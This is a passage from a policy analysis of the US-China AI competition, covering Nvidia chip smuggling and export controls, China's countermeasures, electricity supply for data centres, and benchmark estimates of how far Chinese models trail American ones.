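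Trade statistics suggest a much bigger flow, but they are weak evidence. China's figure for imports of Taiwanese servers is 75 times Taiwan's figure for exports to China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis. If a server made in Taiwan goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import from Taiwan because it classifies imports by where they were made. Such rerouting is common, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

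The prices are better evidence. Servers arriving in China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis estimates this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed them, so they can't account for most of the trade. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, found a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

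The largest estimate is SemiAnalysis's total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, published in November. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so:

1.5 gigawatts ÷ 1.3 kilowatts ≈ 1.2 million H100s

Newer chips do more work per watt, so if the chips were all Blackwells, Nvidia's generation after the H100, the total would be about 2 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's middle estimate was 660,000, but it only covered the period through the end of 2025.

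SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China. A small error in either count greatly changes the difference between them. With some 40 million H100e in the world, a 3% error would be 1.2 million H100e. Most of the underlying data is available only to paying subscribers.

The higher figure would not change the American lead very much. If the Institute for Progress (IFP) included about as much smuggling as Epoch AI in its Chinese total of 4.6 million H100e, SemiAnalysis's estimate would raise that total to between 5 and 6 million and reduce the American lead from about eightfold to six- or sevenfold.

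### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal because Megaspeed was not a Chinese company on paper, but Alibaba had reportedly lent it money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. *New York Times* reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

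Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling, which it denies. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but didn't say how many chips were in those warehouses. Chips sitting in a warehouse earn no rental income, so it's still unclear what they were for.

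In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Two people who know her told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments to China of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported on a Chinese data centre with links to her. Jensen Huang resigned at the board's request, but Nvidia reinstated him later that month (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

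The Megaspeed case also raised doubts about enforcement. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of the company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials there, and that a plan to put Megaspeed on the Entity List stalled for months. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list on November 23.

In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. But when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused him of misleading the public, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang replied that he hadn't lied, because he had believed Megaspeed wasn't diverting chips. He said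 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections gave Nvidia the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look at some boxes.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Because this describes only what Nvidia believed, it leaves open how hard the company looked. He listed new safeguards, including a chief compliance officer and a system called Fleet Intelligence that helps locate chips, but said no company could stop smuggling alone. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

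### The first weeks of the November rule

The rule on remote access has already disrupted the trade in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries there. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in those countries that they can't deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused loans for such projects.

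Chinese AI companies will feel the effects more slowly. Data centres that already serve them have until February to get a licence, so for now the companies are mainly losing the chance to rent more capacity. IFP had expected rented capacity to provide 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that Chinese companies would add in 2027. Without that growth, they would end the year with 7 million H100e instead of 8.8 million. If they also lost everything they rent now, they would have 6 million.

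Some of the computing power could reach Chinese companies in other ways. Nanos and colleagues note that these companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They also believe that the United States is the largest source of smuggled chips. Operators in a hurry to sell their chips may not check buyers closely.

### Signs that the controls work

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount of its own to research. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, including in the technical paper on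 its V3.2 model. Although a shortage is a convenient excuse for trailing, these people have little to gain by telling Washington that its policy hurts them.

Without the controls, China might have bought many more chips. Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before they were imposed. The same share of its 2026 output would be about 5 million H100e, more than all the computing power Chinese companies can use today, including what they smuggle and rent. China's share would probably have fallen anyway as American companies increased their spending, but even half that share would have made a large difference to China's computing power.

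The Council on Foreign Relations modelled what would happen if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. Those sales would take only 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026 and 3% in 2027. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the 2026 chips equally and each put its share in one data centre, each centre would have 750,000 H200s. That is about nine times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus and two thirds that of Colossus 2. China's biggest training runs could then be nearly as large as American ones.

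Sales have been far smaller than this, partly because of American conditions on them and partly because the Chinese government doesn't want its companies to depend on Nvidia. The 40,000 H200s in Grunewald's estimate are just over 1% of the first year's 3 million.

### The case against them

Nvidia argues that the controls give Huawei a protected market in which to grow. In his Senate statement, Huang said that the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, but that Americans should get the best chips first and the most of them. Nvidia has lost market share in China. According to ServerNews, Huawei said in February that its Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's there.

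It is less clear that selling more Nvidia chips would hold Huawei back. Huawei already can't meet demand, so it would probably still sell every chip it makes. But with less competition from Nvidia, Huawei can charge more and spend the extra money on new factories and better software.

The Chinese government has also refused chips that Washington was willing to sell. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and in September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. The Council on Foreign Relations thought in December 2025 that China's refusal of such chips was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better ones. But a year later, with the better H200 on offer, Rhodium Group still describes China as trying to do without American chips. If so,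 Nvidia would win back less of the Chinese market than it hopes if the controls were relaxed, and China would gain less computing power than supporters of the controls fear.

Patel and colleagues defend renting in particular. When Chinese companies rent American chips abroad, American firms earn the profits, and the US government can watch what the customers do and cut them off almost instantly. The customers also have slightly less reason to switch to Chinese chips. Cutting off a company is less effective than it sounds, though, because the company may already have copied its finished models to China. Patel and colleagues don't oppose all controls, but they prefer restrictions on chipmaking tools, like those in the MATCH Act, to restrictions on renting.

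Critics also point to what Chinese companies have achieved with few chips. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The shortage has probably made Chinese engineers better at using chips efficiently. But DeepSeek has published software for running large models efficiently, and American companies can use it on many more chips. Efficiency therefore helps China build a model of a given quality, but does less to close the gap with the United States.

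Some of these models may owe as much to gaps in the controls as to efficient use of chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a US agency began to investigate how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad. Chinese financing documents indicate that an online alcohol retailer's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a company that distributes drones, and that this company rents them to Moonshot inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, its success shows that the controls have gaps, but is little evidence of how well a company could do without American chips.

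### What each side needs to be true

Much of the disagreement is about time, and Rhodium Group traces it to differing views of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who want tighter controls think this could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, so delaying China by even a year or two would be valuable. Nvidia's Huang expects it to be another step in the normal development of AI. China would then have time to replace American chips, and the loss of the Chinese market would outlast the delay. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia wants to sell chips in China.

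Rhodium Group has estimated how the ratio of computing power in the United States to computing power available to Chinese companies would develop under two American policies. The first channels Chinese renting through big American cloud companies. The second enforces the controls strictly and ends H200 licences. These are the ratios for 2030:

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
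|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

If Nvidia is right, China's own chip production would grow quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under deals. The United States would then have 5 times as much computing power as China in 2030 either way, but in 2027 it would have 12 times as much under strict enforcement and 7 times as much under deals. So even on Nvidia's assumptions, the American lead up to 2030 would be no smaller under strict enforcement than under deals. Strict enforcement would hurt the United States afterwards, when China had a large chip industry of its own and no longer needed American suppliers.

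The case for the controls therefore depends on powerful AI arriving before about 2030, or on Chinese chipmaking staying slow for longer than that. It also depends on extra computing power bringing a real advantage, either better models or many more copies of them. And the government has to keep enforcing the rules, since Rhodium Group's ratio of 12 assumes that it stops both smuggling and unregulated renting.

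Nvidia's side is right only if AI develops gradually, the Chinese government lets its companies rely on American chips for years, and Washington is willing to use that reliance as leverage. China's cooperation looks the least likely of the three, given how it has treated the H20.

### How China has responded

China can restrict exports too. On December 3, 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned the sale of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven *rare earths*, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many other parts. China refines most of the world's supply of rare earths.

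In October 2025 China announced much broader rules that closely resembled American ones. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products, even ones it made outside China, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed sales for use in advanced chips case by case. In November China suspended these rules for a year as part of a trade truce, but kept the April licences. Its threat had worked quickly, since Washington suspended some of its own export rules in the same truce.

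Rare earths give China powerful leverage because car makers and arms manufacturers need them as well as chip companies. Using that leverage again would also hurt China, since each interruption in supply gives other countries a reason to open mines and refineries, but those take years to build. Rhodium Group cites fear of Chinese retaliation as one reason Washington will probably not fully enforce its chip controls.

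China is also preparing to control exports of AI itself. On October 16, 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to offer it to foreigners through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler procedure. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

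The draft would do little immediate harm to American AI companies, which don't depend on secret Chinese technology. But many American start-ups build on Chinese open-weight models. They could keep the ones they have already downloaded, but the Chinese government might be able to hold back later ones.

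## Would electricity decide it?

Electricity probably won't decide the race before 2030. China has far more power than its AI chips can use, so building more power plants gives it little extra computing. American companies have trouble connecting new data centres to the grid, but a data centre earns so much that they can afford to build their own generators. A bad shortage would shrink the American lead in computing power without ending it.

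### The two power systems

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 10,600 terawatt-hours (TWh), which was 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). A plant that runs at one gigawatt (GW) all year produces 8.76 TWh.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generation in 2025 | 10,600 TWh | about 4,400 TWh |
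| Capacity added in 2024 | 429 GW | several dozen GW |
| Expected additions from 2026 | about 300 GW a year | about 50 GW a year |
| Extra data-centre demand, 2024 to 2030 | 175 TWh | 240 TWh |
| Extra demand as a share of 2025 generation | 1.7% | 5.5% |

The Chinese figure for 2024 comes from an analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal, and the American one from a 2025 policy paper by Anthropic. The demand forecasts come from *Energy demand from AI* (2025), by the International Energy Agency (IEA). China added more than three times France's entire generating capacity in 2025, and its current five-year plan calls for another 1,500 GW by 2030, two thirds of it renewable. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues expect the United States to add more than 20 GW of solar power, more than 20 GW of batteries and less than 10 GW of gas a year in 2026 and 2027 (*US Grid Constraints*, 2026).

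Data centres can't count on all of this capacity. Wind and solar made up 83% of what China added in 2024, and they produce nothing on a windless night. Grid planners therefore count only a plant's *firm* capacity, which is what it contributes when shortages are likely. Solar panels in one region all produce most at midday, so each new one adds less firm capacity than the last. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculate that the United States adds barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year. China added about 73 GW in 2024 without counting any wind or solar, so its advantage is closer to fivefold than tenfold. The comparison is rough because the American figure is net of plant closures and the Chinese one may not be.

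American electricity demand is rising after many flat years. Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* reports that the US government's energy statisticians expect it to grow from 4,195 TWh in 2025 to 4,379 TWh in 2027. Data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026). Semafor's *AI buildout reshapes global energy grids* gives a forecast that AI alone could use up to 5.3% of China's electricity by 2030. That is much higher than the IEA's forecast implies, but a power system that adds 300 GW a year could probably supply it.

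### Why American data centres wait

The United States is short of electricity at particular sites during the busiest hours, not overall. PJM, the largest American grid, which runs from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, fell about 6.5 GW short of the capacity it needed for its usual safety margin in its 2027–28 auction. The main Texas grid forecasts that it won't be able to meet demand in the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country's spare firm capacity to disappear by 2027.

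New plants can't fill the gap quickly. A gas turbine, or the large transformer that connects a power plant to the grid, now takes three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. A new gas plant therefore takes at least four years. Since 2020, developers in PJM have cancelled about 24 GW of projects that already had signed grid agreements, mostly because of permits, late equipment or financing. New transmission lines take four to eight years in rich countries. Utilities sometimes promise a data centre 500 megawatts (MW) for 2027 and later change the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

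Local opposition adds to the delays. In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, Jamison (2026) expects the results of the 2026 elections to push developers out of some states and into others with worse sites and longer waits for power. He thinks this will make AI more expensive, but he doesn't expect Americans to use less of it.

Using the existing grid better could be part of the answer. Utilities build enough plants to meet demand in a few peak hours, and much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, written for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) explains that the grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times. That is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were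 easy.

### Generators on site

Many companies are building their own power plants instead. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis runs largely on gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, where approval may have been faster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the site's generating capacity at about 1.3 GW. At an earlier site, xAI, now part of SpaceX, used turbines to get a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days.

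A data centre with its own plant needs spare generators, because it can't draw power from the grid when one fails. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that a site has to build 30% to 70% more gas capacity than it uses. AI companies can avoid some of this cost by accepting interruptions. Many of Meta's AI data centres have no backup generators and an uptime target of only 99%, which allows more than three days of outages a year.

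Forecasters disagree about how much on-site power data centres will use. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think on-site power could pass 40 GW in the United States alone by 2028. The IEA doubts that generators will be available fast enough, and its satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of the planned American projects have begun clearing land or building. SemiAnalysis replies that makers of smaller engines and fuel cells have already eased the turbine shortage. The IEA's evidence from building sites is a good reason not to rely on the higher forecast.

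The turbines can pollute the air for people who live nearby. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, rose sharply near Colossus 1 after its turbines arrived. Data centres' effect on electricity bills is less clear. According to an independent market monitor, they caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. But between 2020 and 2025, retail prices often rose less in states with many data centres than in the rest of the country.

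The United States also depends on China for some electrical equipment. It imports transformers from China and other countries, and the IEA warns that data centres rely on a few suppliers, notably Chinese ones, for batteries and power electronics. China could restrict these exports, as it did with rare earths.

### Western power and eastern users

China's best sites for wind and solar power are in its thinly populated west, far from most of its companies and internet users. Under a policy called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", the government steers large data centres to hubs there and requires those hubs to get 80% of their electricity from green sources.

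The distance causes little delay for most AI work. A signal in optical fibre covers 2,000 kilometres in about ten milliseconds, far less than the roughly quarter of a second that DeepSeek's system on Huawei chips takes to begin an answer. Work that needs an immediate response still has to stay near its users.

Keeping the supply steady is harder. China AI Dispatch's *The Grid* reports that a data centre opened in June 2026 in Zhongwei, in the Ningxia region, with a direct line from 500 MW of wind and solar power that bypasses the public grid. If those plants average a quarter of their maximum output, they can supply 125 MW continuously, but only with a lot of storage. That would run about 42,000 H100e if each used as much power as at Huawei's Horinger campus, including cooling. The government's new energy plan calls for "compute-power coordination", which means planning data centres and power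 supplies together.

### Matching Colossus 2 with Huawei chips

Huawei's chips need much more electricity than Nvidia's for the same computing. The difference shows up in the *IT power* of data centres, which is the power that goes to the computers and not to cooling. At Horinger and Colossus 2:

170 MW ÷ 81,000 H100e ≈ 2.1 kilowatts per H100e

946 MW ÷ 1,112,000 H100e ≈ 0.85 kilowatts per H100e

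Both results are estimates. Epoch AI's power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It estimated Horinger's chip count from the site's power, so the 2.1 figure depends on its assumptions about Huawei's servers. A separate Epoch AI list puts Colossus 2's power higher, at 1,246 MW, but that would still be only 1.1 kilowatts per H100e.

To match Colossus 2, a site like Horinger would need:

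1,112,000 × 2.1 kilowatts ≈ 2.3 GW

That is slightly more than the planned size of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest future site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and other losses could raise the total to 3.3 GW, about 1% of the capacity China plans to add in an average year. If all the power came from wind and solar plants averaging a quarter of their maximum output, China would need about 13 GW of them, or 4% of a year's additions.

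The chips would be much harder to find. Matching Colossus 2 would take nearly 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. Horinger has spare power. Epoch AI expects Horinger's four AI buildings to use only 216 of their 286 MW once all are running, because it assumes that about a quarter of the racks are empty.

Huawei's next chip may not use less power for the same computing. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building, which will use Ascend 950s, works out to about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 4.4 GW including cooling, still less than 2% of the generating capacity China adds in a year.

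### Can cheap power make up for weak chips?

This idea spread in 2025, after Huawei introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* pointed out that it had five times as many chips as Nvidia's rival system, each about a third as fast, so it delivered almost twice the computing power. It also used about four times the electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* concluded that the system suited a country with plenty of energy and too few advanced chips. Elon Musk went further, predicting that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity.

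The argument works for a single system, and a Chinese company that has the chips can afford to run them. It fails for the country as a whole, because the method takes five times as many chips and China is short of them. Electricity can make up for chips that waste power, but not for a shortage of chips.

Cheap power doesn't save much money either. According to Tom's Hardware, power cost $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. Suppose a Chinese site gets that price, while power costs $100 at Colossus 2. Suppose also that cooling adds 40% to each site's electricity use, and that each site's building and equipment last five years.

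| Cost per H100e per year | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $1,400 | $1,000 |
| Buildings and equipment | $15,800 | $6,400 |

Horinger pays more for electricity per unit of computing than Colossus 2, even though its electricity price is little more than half as high. Free electricity would cut Horinger's total costs by only about 8%, and it would still cost more than twice as much as Colossus 2. Cheap power does let operators keep old chips in use for longer, which matters more in a country that can't easily replace them.

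### Could a shortage cost the United States its lead?

OpenAI has warned that the United States can't keep its advantage in AI if an "electron gap" with China persists. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Congress in 2025 that the country needed energy "in all forms" and quickly. Anthropic has also pointed to China's faster building. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, described electricity as the tightest limit on American computing. Both AI companies want policy changes from the government. OpenAI is asking for lighter regulation of new power plants, and Anthropic proposed leasing federal land to developers so they could avoid state and local zoning.

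Ostrovsky thinks American supply will "probably" keep up, even if AI data centres need 100 GW by 2030, which is close to the 120 GW that all American industry averaged in 2025. His main reason is that power costs little compared with chips, so anyone who can pay for the chips can pay for the power. The IEA is more cautious about the next few years. It expects data centres worldwide to use 950 TWh in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, and says that bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely.

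Suppose, pessimistically, that American companies could build no power plants of their own in 2027 and got only half of the 15 GW of firm capacity that the grid adds. Those 7.5 GW would run about 6.3 million more H100e at Colossus 2's efficiency, with cooling included. The Institute for Progress expects Chinese companies to add 4.2 million that year. The United States would then end 2027 with about five times as much computing power as China. It has eight times as much now, and would have about eleven times as much at the end of 2027 if American growth continued at its recent pace.

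More efficient chips would reduce the effect of limited power. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. If the real gain is half that, the same 7.5 GW would run about 17 million H100e and the ratio would be about six. China can't do the same because its factories can't make chips as efficient as Nvidia's.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* expects the danger to come after 2030, when China may have its own advanced lithography machines and American power shortages may be worse. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. At Horinger's efficiency, these would need 35 to 53 GW, more than a tenth of what China plans to build in a year. China could probably supply that. The United States would have trouble adding as much in a year if its grid were still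 growing by 15 to 20 GW a year and on-site power were closer to the IEA's forecast than to SemiAnalysis's.

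## How far behind are Chinese models?

For most of 2026, the best Chinese models have been about as good as the best American models were four to eight months earlier. The lag is longest on hard tests that developers could not see in advance, and almost zero on some popular leaderboards. Since October, American companies have widened their lead on the newest index.

### From scores to months

Analysts measure the lag in months by combining many tests into one scale and plotting the best American score over time. The *backward-looking gap* is the time since that score passed the Chinese model's current level. The *forward-looking gap* is the time Chinese models will need to reach the current American level.

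*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), estimates how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed US models on Epoch AI's combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. K3's estimated score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models released on February 5 and March 5, 2026. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. But its score could plausibly be anywhere from 153.9 to 158.2, which is roughly the range from GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), so K3 could have been seven months behind or less than three.

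For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, with an estimated score of 161. K3 was 5.5 points short of that, and Moonshot's models had been gaining about 13.8 points a year:

5.5 ÷ 13.8 ≈ 0.4 years, or 4.8 months after K3

Adding the 3.3 months between Mythos Preview and K3 gives a lag of about eight months. scaling01 fitted trend lines and got a lag of 8.6 months for Moonshot and 11 for Chinese models as a whole.

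The backward-looking gap depends on how fast the leader improved in the past, while the forward-looking gap depends on how fast the follower will improve. If the United States or China builds a country of geniuses first, the forward-looking gap is how long the other will take to build one. Estimating that gap requires a forecast, so nearly all published estimates measure the backward-looking gap.

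### CAISI's tests

The US government's measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The two that were not public were PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

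CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which researchers developed for exams. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's closest American match was GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with models only two months old.

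In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. At hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 42 | 44 | 78 | 80 |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21 | not tested | 41 | 57 |
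| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 32 | 71 | 66 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75 | 74 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91 | 90 | 96 | 93 |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | 96 | 96 | 96 | 98 |

The estimated gap may have fallen from eight months to six partly because the tests changed. Between the two evaluations, CAISI added ExploitBench and dropped the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 had scored 79%. On the tests both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 was clearly better than V4 Pro only at the hacking puzzles.

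CAISI gives no overall figure for Kimi K3 because it and Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking. They gave K3 41 software flaws to exploit. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times. K3's overall hacking score has wide error bars because it comes from the 41 exploit tasks alone.

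### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between Chinese and American models. For each day since 2023, it measures how long ago the best American score was last at or below the best Chinese score, treating differences of up to one point as ties. The gap averaged seven months through December 2025 and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

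A daily average includes the waits between Chinese releases. The backward-looking gap grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. CAISI's figures, and scaling01's for K3, are for newly released models, so they measure the gap soon after a drop. The average gap over the same months would be longer.

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. From January to May 2026, it found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A Mozilla report also found a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

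Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag uses a generous rule for catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

The choice of starting date matters just as much. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a little above GPT-5 from August 2025 and a little below Gemini 3 Pro from November. Epoch's rule would measure the lag from Gemini 3 Pro and give five months, while CAISI, which names the closest older model, would probably measure it from GPT-5 and give eight.

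### Gaps in per cent

Stanford University's AI Index said in April that the gap had "effectively closed". Its evidence included a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7%, or about 40 points. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 had trailed the top American model by only 0.4%.

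The percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing the models. A 40-point lead means that voters prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage on everyday questions, where many answers are good enough and voters choose by taste, but it is larger than it was a year earlier.

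Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also publishes the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10% to 15% in the year before June 2026 and was 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that it fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

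Percentage differences like these also shrink as tests become too easy. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 90.4% of questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 95.5%. The scores differ by about 5%, but V4 Pro made about twice as many mistakes.

### October to December 2026

The newest large comparison is version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index, which the firm introduced on October 27. The best American model then led the best Chinese one by 12 points. Huxiu reports that the lead had grown to 18 points by early December, as the top American score rose from 58 to 65 and the top Chinese score from 46 to 47. Claude Fable 5.2 now ranks first. Artificial Analysis's *MiniMax-M4* lists the leading Chinese model at 47 points, tied with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

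| Model | Developer | Rank | Index score | Changes to large code bases | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M4 | MiniMax | 12 | 47 | 33% | $1.74 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 13 | 47 | 25% | $3.68 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 15 | 42 to 47 | 26% | not given |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | 16 | 42 | 28% | $5.08 |

Most of the coding and cost figures come from IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). OpenAI's second-tier model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scores 57 at $1.01 per task, so the Chinese models are no longer cheaper at this level. Artificial Analysis lists MiniMax M4 as proprietary, so a comparison of open and closed models would now miss one of China's two best models.

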